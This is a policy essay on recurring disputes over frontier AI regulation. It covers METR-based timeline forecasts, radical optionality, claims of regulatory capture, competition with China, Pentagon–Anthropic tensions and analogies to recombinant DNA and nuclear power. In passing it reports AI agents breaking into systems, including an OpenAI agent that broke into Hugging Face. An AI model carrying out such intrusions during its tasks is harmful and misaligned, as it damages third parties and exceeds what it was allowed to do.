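Short time horizons are easier to defend when independent forecasters share them. The best-known forecasters are at the AI Futures Project, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo founded after leaving the company in 2024. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario with an intelligence explosion in 2027.

On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) brought their forecasts forward sharply in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless the industry deliberately slows down. By this they mean AI good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

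Their main evidence was a report by METR, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article, METR combined the results of many tests into one score. Anthropic's models had been gaining about 15 points a year, but from October 2025 they gained about 29 a year, which METR estimated as 1.9 times the earlier pace. METR guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed by October 2026. On these figures, AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would have otherwise, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. Lifland and his co-authors calculate that this puts the world five months ahead of their own scenario.

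The 80% is the weakest figure, and METR called it a guess and said it was very uncertain. The 1.9 could also be wrong, since other reasonable assumptions gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and at 1.1 there would be almost no speed-up to explain. 凤凰网 reports that METR ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause, but cut the evidence for this from the public version. The cut may have been necessary to protect Anthropic's secrets, but it means outsiders cannot check the claim, which is the kind of private information problem that Fearon describes.

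Most of the methods the forecasters tried dated the arrival of a superhuman researcher to between early 2027 and the middle of 2028. The agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because they rely on much of the same recent data from one company. The forecasters published quickly and warned of possible errors, though they thought these very unlikely to change the main conclusion. Officials should also know that the forecasters want a pause in frontier development, though that doesn't make them wrong.

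### How earlier forecasts fared

Kokotajlo has a good record over the longer run. In 2021 he wrote an imaginary history of the next five years, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* found that it read like a garbled but reasonable account of the first four. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, helped write *AI 2027*, so he is not a neutral judge.

The group's more precise forecasts have changed a lot. In January 2026 it complained that the press had misreported its views and said it had never been confident that human-level AI would arrive in 2027, according to a summary in Longterm Wiki's *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027*. Kokotajlo's middle estimate then for an "automated coder", an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers, was late 2029. By April it had moved to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's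 *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) hardly changed the dates in their next update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, but they admitted that their old method had "huge weaknesses". It relied on the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, and nobody knew how long those tasks would have to be before AI could replace a programmer. They now preferred to measure how much AI speeds programmers up. METR's report still surprised them less than three months later. Even their boldest August forecast had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November.

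A sceptic can fairly say that dates which move by a year or more within months are no basis for a law. The forecasters can answer, also fairly, that they changed their minds when the evidence changed and published their mistakes. The August forecast was wrong because it was too cautious, so it doesn't support the argument that nothing much is happening, though it does show that people shouldn't put much trust in the exact month.

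### How officials use such forecasts

Policymakers listen to forecasters, but there is little sign that forecasts decide policy. Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on disaster management on 30 September 2026, according to the AI Futures Project, and Ursula von der Leyen cited an early date for human-level reasoning in 2025. Yet Trump's executive order on frontier models applies based on how well a model can hack, and the FRONTIER Act applies based on computation and money. Officials can measure all of these today and defend them in court.

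A forecast of when AI will surpass experts also doesn't give the chance of a disaster, which the official in the worked example needed. Suppose the official assumes, again as an invented figure, that AI better than top experts would bring a 10% chance of the $1 trillion loss. At the low end of the forecasters' range, a 35% chance of such AI makes the loss 3.5% likely, and the rule is not worth $30 billion. At the high end, a 65% chance makes the loss 6.5% likely, and the rule is barely worth it.

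### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock wrote their essay for governments in exactly this position. They recommend avoiding heavy regulation for now and building up the government's ability to regulate well later, a strategy they call radical optionality. They start from four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility of "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, within ten years.
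2. Nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to govern it.
3. A technology with such military importance will need some government oversight.
4. Building the ability to provide that oversight takes years.

The government would collect reports from developers, protect whistleblowers, hire experts, test models itself and help companies guard their weights. Agencies would define "frontier model", because they can update a definition faster than Congress can amend a law. Winter and Bullock point out that SB 1047's cost test would have been out of date within months, because DeepSeek built R1 on a model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million.

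The strategy's proponents call it radical because they would spend almost without limit on it. Another invented example shows why even a sceptic might agree to spend something. Suppose an official sees a 10% chance that AI is on a dangerous course, which would make the $1 trillion disaster 50% likely, and a 90% chance that there is no danger. The overall risk is 5%, so the official rejects the $30 billion rule. But if government experts could find out in time which course AI is on, the official would adopt the rule only if it was needed, and the expected gain in that case would be $220 billion. Since there is a 10% chance of that case, finding out is worth $22 billion. By comparison, CAISI's budget was $15 million.

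No real test would give such a clear answer, so the true value is lower. But it would have to be more than a thousand times lower before CAISI's budget seemed excessive.

The most serious objection is that standing powers invite abuse. An official with a new power will look for occasions to use it, and a president might use it to punish opponents. Because of this risk, Winter and Bullock leave emergency powers, such as a broader Defense Production Act, out of their proposal. They cite the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, where the government seemed to them to be abusing the kind of power it might need in a real emergency. They want elected politicians to supervise the agencies, and suggest a law allowing officials to use only AI systems that reliably refuse illegal orders.

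Reporting and testing are less dangerous than a power to shut a company down, but they still carry risks. An agency that has studied a model for a month knows its weak points and is well placed to ask for a delay, and a company that depends on the government's goodwill will find it hard to refuse. Refusing to create new emergency powers also leaves the old ones in place. The export controls of June 2026, for example, relied on an existing law. Better-informed officials might have asked for a smaller fix, or they might have acted sooner and against more companies.

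The strategy also needs time. If hiring and training the staff takes years, and Lifland and his co-authors are right about 2027, much of the new capacity will arrive too late. Winter and Bullock accept that preparation may stop being enough once a serious danger is near, and the disagreement is over whether it is near yet. Amodei, who had also favoured measures that kept options open, decided in June that it was time for binding rules. In July Bullock (2026) was still advising governments to avoid over-regulation in the short term.

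## Competing explanations for why the dispute returns

Different expectations about AI don't fully explain why the dispute returns. If they did, companies would usually ask for strict rules soon and officials would usually delay those rules, but the seven cases fit that pattern only part of the time.

| Case | Trigger | Who wanted the rule | Who resisted | Legal tool | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
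| Licences and Biden's order, 2023–25 | ChatGPT | Altman, some senators, Biden | Republican lawmakers, business groups, Trump | Defense Production Act | Reporting duty, revoked in January 2025 |
| EU model rules, 2021–26 | ChatGPT, midway through the drafting | European Parliament | France, Germany and Italy; several developers in part | AI Act | Binding duties, enforceable since August 2026 |
| California bills and preemption, 2024–26 | Fear of catastrophe, no federal law | Wiener; Anthropic, at first with doubts | OpenAI, Google and Meta in 2024; Trump | State law | Liability vetoed, disclosure signed, moratorium defeated |
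| Pentagon contract, 2025–26 | Talks over terms of use | Defense Department | Anthropic | Two purchasing laws | One designation struck down, one upheld |
| Export controls and release review, 2026 | Mythos, then Amazon's warning | White House, Commerce Department | Anthropic; OpenAI complied unhappily | Export law, an executive order | Controls lifted after 18 days; a secret, officially voluntary review |
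| Pacing, 2026 | July break-ins, faster AI research | Company staff and several chief executives | Trump, Sacks, Huang | None | Voluntary accord without a speed limit |
| Federal bills, 2026 | Mythos and the summer's incidents | Members of both parties, three chief executives | Trump, some senators | Proposed statutes | No law by early December |

Most of the disputes began after a new event, such as the launch of ChatGPT or a break-in by AI agents. The dispute over SB 1047 came closest to starting from a forecast alone. American presidents of both parties then used laws written for other purposes, because Congress had passed none to regulate frontier AI. Negotiators usually kept duties to disclose information and dropped powers to stop a model. Among these governments, only the EU has put a power to stop a model into a law about AI.

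Both sides keep changing their positions, though. OpenAI called for licensing in 2023, opposed California's bill in 2024 and proposed limits on its own models in 2026. Trump revoked a rule that only required reports, and seventeen months later his officials took two models off the market.

### Regulatory capture

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often want regulation and get it designed for their own benefit. A licence requirement, for example, keeps out new competitors, and the resulting higher prices cost each customer too little for them to organise against it. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines regulatory capture more broadly, as industry influence that results in policy harmful to the public interest, including regulation that is too weak or absent. Under this definition, a company that persuades Congress to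 pass a good law has not engaged in capture.

Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts, whose main worry was weak rules. Fifteen described companies steering the debate towards some problems and away from others, and thirteen mentioned lobbying. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) counts 249 instances of capture in 100 news articles, often justified by the claim that regulation stifles innovation. Neither study can show how much policy would have differed without the companies. Wei's experts came from universities, government and civil society, and Birhane's team says it did not try to measure the extent of capture.

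David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, made the opposite charge, that Anthropic was seeking strict rules to hurt its competitors. In October 2025 Jack Clark of Anthropic published an essay that described AI as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine" (Quartz, *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation*). Sacks replied the next day that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He said the company was principally responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging start-ups.

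Sacks's argument is serious because a start-up has no compliance department to keep up with the laws of many states. He returned to it in August 2026, writing that a "DMV for AI" would leave models waiting for approval. According to Sacks, Amodei thinks frontier AI is too powerful to distribute, while Sacks thinks it is "too powerful to centralize" (Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*).

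Clark called the original attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week after the attack, Amodei (2025) responded in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He pointed out that SB 53 exempts smaller companies from most of its requirements, and said that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He added that harming start-ups would make no sense for Anthropic because they are among its most important customers. The Decoder noted that no other major AI company openly backed the bill. This weakens Sacks's accusation, because a law that protected incumbents should have attracted support from more than one of them.

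Sacks is a venture capitalist, and rules that burden start-ups hurt their investors. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, called his accusation of regulatory capture convenient for those who want AI to advance as fast as possible. Wei and colleagues also doubt the sincerity of some companies that accuse others of capture. Sacks could still be right, but people who make this accusation deserve as much suspicion about their motives as the companies they accuse.

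### Who pays for compliance

Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, provides the best evidence on costs. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reviews the research and cites one study that found a 2.1% fall in technology firms' profits, and another that found firms stored 26% less data while their production costs rose by only 0.1% to 0.6%. The more reliable finding is that the costs fell mainly on small firms, while large ones gained from the market concentration that followed.

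Fixed costs explain much of why the dispute returns. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) reports estimates that complying with the EU's AI Act could cost up to €400,000 for some systems. That would be 40% of the budget of a €1 million project but only 0.4% of a €100 million one, so the same law is much harder on the smaller project.

Frontier laws mostly avoid the problem by exempting small firms. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) estimates that training a model with 10^26 operations costs about $100 million, which few start-ups can afford. New York and California both apply their heavier duties only to companies with revenue above $500 million, and New York also exempts accredited universities doing academic research, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026).

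Compliance work is also small compared with the cost of such a model. *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), a memo on the European Parliament's draft rules, assumed that compliance for one model would take five people three months. The Commerce Department estimated that its proposed reporting rule would take 333 hours. AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US?* tested that figure by the odd method of asking three language models, which gave first-year estimates of 280, 380 and 1,140 hours. Even the highest is about seven months of work for one person.

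So the charge is weak against the laws Anthropic had supported when Sacks made it, but stronger against what the company wanted a year later. By then it had begun to push states to go beyond transparency rules. Cesar Fernandez, Anthropic's head of state policy, told WIRED that it was hard to imagine a start-up reaching the $500 million threshold. WIRED replied that competing at the frontier now takes billions of dollars, so a handful of promising start-ups could arguably reach it.

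In October 2026 Sacks also objected that Anthropic's draft bill treated any model trained with more than 10^25 operations as a frontier model, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). That is a tenth of California's threshold. At the price above, such a model would cost about $10 million to train, and the price keeps falling. One safety argument for the lower threshold is that dangerous models may also become cheap to train. But Sacks was right that a bill with this threshold and no adequate exemption for small firms would eventually cover many companies far from the frontier.

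Groups outside the AI industry might also capture a regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies could try to protect their incomes by pressing a central AI agency to hold back useful products. Tennessee's musicians, for example, played a small part in defeating the federal moratorium, though they were defending an existing law.

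### What capture predicts

Capture through strict rules would explain why Altman asked for licences, but it doesn't easily explain why OpenAI stopped asking in 2025, when it was larger and had more to protect from newcomers. Capture through weak rules fits the events better, since it predicts that California would replace liability with disclosure, that New York would cut its bill down to match, that large companies would lobby for a moratorium, and that the White House accord would let them police themselves. Neither version predicts the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic or the export controls, which hurt the company that was supposedly capturing the government.

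A theory that allows for both strict and weak rules can explain almost any law, so it needs a test. A company's support for a rule that would raise its own costs is a poor test, because the rule may raise a rival's costs more. Suppose annual outside evaluations would cost Anthropic $20 million, because it already admits evaluators, and a rival $60 million (the figures are invented). Anthropic would pay more than it does now but gain an advantage over the rival. The same doubt applies to its position on a Massachusetts bill that would make developers hire independent evaluators every four months. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic disagreed with other technology firms about the bill.

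Losses that a company bears alone are better evidence of its motives. Amodei says Anthropic gave up significant revenue by refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control, and rivals were free to take those customers. Refusing the Pentagon's terms put far more at risk. A company interested only in favourable regulation would probably have signed. On the other hand, the October draft would have let companies pay evaluators who had certified themselves, which is the kind of weak rule that regulatory capture would be expected to produce.

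Sincerity and self-interest can also work together. The economist Bruce Yandle observed that Baptists and bootleggers both gained from laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. The Baptists made the moral argument for the laws, and the bootleggers got more customers. The R Street Institute, which favours light regulation, compares AI safety advocates to the Baptists. If the comparison is right, proof that Amodei believes his warnings would not rule out regulatory capture by the industry. The warnings could also be true even if he profits from them.

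### Competition with China

Sacks also argues that an American approval process would handicap the United States against China, "which will not adopt the same constraints". Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off, and OpenAI warned the government that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake America by 2030. People can take the dangers of AI seriously and still argue for speed. If powerful AI is coming anyway, and an authoritarian government would use it to dominate others, a rule that binds only the more responsible country could make the world less safe.

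Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, finds three assumptions in this reasoning:

1. A lead gained by moving faster will last.
2. Safety rules slow developers down substantially.
3. Arriving first without safeguards makes a country safer.

He rejects all three. He answers the first by citing a performance gap between American and Chinese systems that shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. He answers the second by arguing that clear rules attract investment and reduce uncertainty. On the third, he argues that deregulation makes it easier for adversaries to obtain the same dangerous abilities and encourages each country to deploy systems it cannot control.

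His first objection depends on how AI develops. A short lead matters little if new abilities keep spreading within months, but a three-month lead might grow if AI starts to design its own successors. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion therefore has a stronger reason to race, but also a stronger reason for caution, and Amodei has often argued for both.

The second objection is only partly convincing, because much of the research behind it concerns environmental rules. Still, a rule's effect depends on what it delays, so a 30-day review before release would reduce America's lead less than a limit on development would. Kahn adds that China already has stricter rules than America on labelling AI-generated content. China is therefore not an unregulated rival, though its labelling rules don't show that it would hold back a dangerous model.

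The race explains Trump's revocation of Biden's order, the attempted moratorium, part of Altman's change of mind and the rejection of pacing. It explains the EU's postponed rules less directly, because Europe was also worried about falling behind America. It is a poor explanation for the Pentagon's decision to blacklist a leading American developer. In June officials cited Chinese spying as a reason to restrict Fable, so fear of China produced both the demand for speed and the most drastic restriction so far. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* found the same conflict inside the administration, where officials defended deregulation in public but admitted in private that they could not leave the industry entirely alone.

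The argument also predates current fears about superintelligence. The AI Now Institute, a critic of the large technology companies, says that opponents of a federal privacy law and of antitrust reforms in 2022 used it too. Birhane and colleagues list the national interest among the three most common justifications for capture. Using the same argument against such different rules looks opportunistic, but it could still be valid against one of them.

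One way to test whether companies and governments mean what they say about staying ahead of China is to see whether they accept losses to do it. Nvidia and Oracle have objected to export controls that cost them sales. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in return for a 25% share for the US government. Supporters of such sales say they keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. That strategy is coherent, but it does not treat every month of lead as decisive. Anthropic wants strict limits on chip sales, but it buys chips and so loses little by supporting them. The customers it turned away are better evidence of what it believes.

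### Political conflict and retaliation

Lee (2025) wrote in *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* that White House frustration with the company had been building for months before Sacks's post. On 12 February 2026 Anthropic pledged $20 million to Public First, while Leading the Future planned to spend $125 million (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety*, 2026). Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum twelve days after the pledge. The timing suggests a connection, but the Pentagon had been asking for the same contract terms since the autumn.

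Retaliation explains the Pentagon case better than any forecast does, and one of the two courts found that retaliation occurred. It may also explain why officials reacted so sharply to Anthropic's manner in June. It explains little about the EU, and it does not explain disagreements between political allies, such as Newsom's veto of a fellow Democrat's bill. It also does not explain why OpenAI had to hold back GPT-5.6 despite getting on well with the White House.

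The best test of whether the government was retaliating or had a sincere security concern would be to compare how it treated two companies that did the same thing. OpenAI's Pentagon contract doesn't allow that comparison, because OpenAI accepted the "all lawful purposes" clause that Anthropic refused. If a company friendly to the president ever refuses a delay or a contract term, the government's response will be better evidence about retaliation than any so far. Internal messages would also help. If the security concern was sincere, it should appear in them before the quarrel became public, and officials should have applied it to other suppliers with similar models.

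A government can struggle with companies for control without holding a grudge against them. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes a government that gradually takes charge of a technology it needs, whoever is president. First it demands information, then it sets conditions on releases, and finally it brings the companies into its military and intelligence work. Biden's reporting rule belongs to the first stage and the events of June 2026 to the second. On this view, the Pentagon could have clashed with any supplier that had become hard to replace and claimed a veto.

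This theory covers both administrations, which a personal feud cannot explain. It is harder to separate from the explanation based on beliefs, because officials would be unlikely to want control of models they thought unimportant. It also predicts a steady increase in control, but Trump began his term by abolishing the reporting rule. The article allows for such reversals by predicting that most of the movement toward control will come through crises. That fits 2026 well, but it makes the theory hard to refute.

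### Unequal knowledge

Officials usually learn what a new model can do from the company that built it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) notes that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to experts in the field, most of whom work for interested companies. Nine of the 17 people whom Wei and colleagues interviewed said that AI companies use this advantage by choosing what to release and when.

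*Regulating AI* (Callander, 2025) adds a political side to Collingridge's dilemma. It describes a race between a government learning which rules it needs and an industry gaining the power to block them. A government learns what harm a technology does mainly by watching people use it. But as more people use it, the industry earns more money and employs more voters, and it can use both to block new rules. By the time officials know which rule they want, they may no longer have the power to impose it.

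Callander also cites a model he developed with H. Li, in which firms know more than the regulator about possible harms. The regulator struggles to get this information because the firms hope to profit from the technology. Competition makes this harder, since a company that admits a fault may lose customers to one that keeps quiet. But competitors can also expose each other's faults, as when Amazon, which sells its own AI models, told officials about the weakness in Fable. Callander hopes that divided companies will similarly reveal what they know when they lobby against one another. The fight between Leading the Future and Public First has divided the industry in this way, but their advertisements taught voters very little about AI.

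The unequal-knowledge explanation predicts that governments will demand information, which is the most common demand in the seven cases. Biden's order, the AI Act, SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act all require reports from developers. The explanation also fits the dispute over Fable, where officials and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the problem was and the public couldn't see either side's full evidence. It doesn't explain why states and Congress fight over preemption, or the central issue in the Pentagon case, where both sides knew what the two exclusions meant but disagreed about who should decide.

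If a lack of information causes the disputes, sharing information should reduce them, but the evidence for this is mixed. Anthropic and the government worked together for two and a half weeks in June, after which the controls ended. But officials had already been examining GPT-5.6 for about a month when they asked OpenAI to delay it. Better tests can measure how well a model hacks, but governments and companies could still disagree about how much risk to accept.

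Giving outsiders access could also help distinguish sincere belief from private knowledge. If company leaders are mostly exaggerating, independent evaluators with full access should end up less worried than the leaders say they are. METR's examination of Anthropic led forecasters to shorten their timelines. This is some evidence against exaggeration, but it concerns the speed of progress more than the danger.

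### Mueller's objection to both stories

Milton Mueller of the Internet Governance Project (2026) thinks most people in this debate have accepted at least one of two misleading stories. One is that AI may become an uncontrollable superintelligence, so the world must slow down together. The other is that America is in a race with China and must speed up alone. The two stories require opposite policies, yet governments and companies try to believe both. He calls Executive Order 14409 "schizophrenic" because it praises light regulation in one section and sets up a review of new models in another. He is equally critical of Anthropic for seeking a worldwide slowdown, which would need China's help, while trying to deny China advanced chips.

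Mueller prefers a third account, in which AI is part of a global digital economy. Chinese and American firms buy from each other, customers choose from both, and markets reward what works. Semiconductors are the world's third most traded product, after oil and cars, and their supply chain runs through South Korea, Japan, Taiwan and China. He would study what AI does in particular industries and what it costs, and approach its governance much like internet governance.

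His account explains much that the others miss, including why cheap Chinese open-weight models won business customers during the summer of 2026 while Washington argued about restricting American ones. It also explains why the disputes produce so much confusion, since a government that believes both stories will change direction whenever one seems more urgent.

The best reply to Mueller is that markets do not discipline a company for harm to people who are neither its customers nor its suppliers. Hugging Face had not bought the OpenAI agent that broke into it, and a hospital cannot protect itself from a hacker by choosing a different chatbot. Bullock also dates officials' change of position to the announcement of Mythos, which suggests they did not need a story about omnipotent machines to become worried. Mueller can answer that people have managed software flaws for decades by finding and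 fixing them, without a licensing system, but this answer holds only as long as defenders can install repairs before attackers exploit the flaws.

The two stories are also less contradictory than Mueller suggests, because two rivals can distrust each other and still share an interest in avoiding a disaster. During the Cold War, the United States raced the Soviet Union for nuclear weapons, restricted the technology its allies could sell to Moscow, and negotiated arms treaties with the Soviets. But he is right that an agreement on pacing without China would be worth little.

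### Two earlier technologies

In 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to suspend some experiments with recombinant DNA because they feared creating a dangerous microbe. Recombinant DNA combines genes from different organisms. Scientists met at Asilomar in California the following February to agree on precautions, and in 1976 the National Institutes of Health turned these into guidelines for the research it funded. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, worried about work at Harvard, imposed its own temporary halt. Congress considered several bills in 1977. By then many scientists thought the danger was smaller than they had feared and lobbied against a law, and none of the bills passed.

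Much of this resembles AI policy since 2023. Experts raised the alarm, a local government acted before the national one, and some of those who had asked for caution later resisted legislation. Biotechnology was barely an industry in 1974, so commercial motives cannot explain the first warning. Scientists did have an interest in avoiding outside supervision, but they had also learned that the experiments were turning out safer than expected. That makes it more plausible that Altman's growing doubts about regulation were partly sincere, although the 2026 evidence on AI agents pointed to greater risk.

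Nuclear power produced the other familiar arguments, which were about liability, the regulator's conflicting roles and the states' power to set their own rules. American companies could build reactors under a federal licence from 1954, but they were reluctant to until Congress limited their liability for accidents in 1957. A single agency both promoted and regulated nuclear power until 1974, when Congress split it after critics complained that the two jobs conflicted. When Minnesota tried to set stricter limits than the federal government on radioactive releases from a power plant, the federal courts ruled that federal law overrode the state's.

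Kahn counters the China argument by noting that America won the Cold War despite fairly strict rules on nuclear material. The comparison is weaker than it sounds because the civilian rules barely affected the arms race. The government built its weapons in its own plants, largely outside the licensing system for civilian reactors. Anthropic and OpenAI sell the same basic technology to ordinary customers and to the military, so a rule that slows one use may slow the other.

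Fights over licences, liability, preemption and regulatory capture are therefore normal for a dangerous new technology, and would probably have come to AI even if nobody had predicted superintelligence. AI is less usual in two ways. First, the companies know more about it than the government does, whereas the US government had developed nuclear technology itself and knew more about it than the first private operators. Second, some people expect AI to start designing its own successors within a few years, which neither the biologists nor the reactor builders expected of their inventions. Those people cannot be content with the slow correction that worked for recombinant DNA, where the guidelines came first and the evidence arrived in time to relax them.
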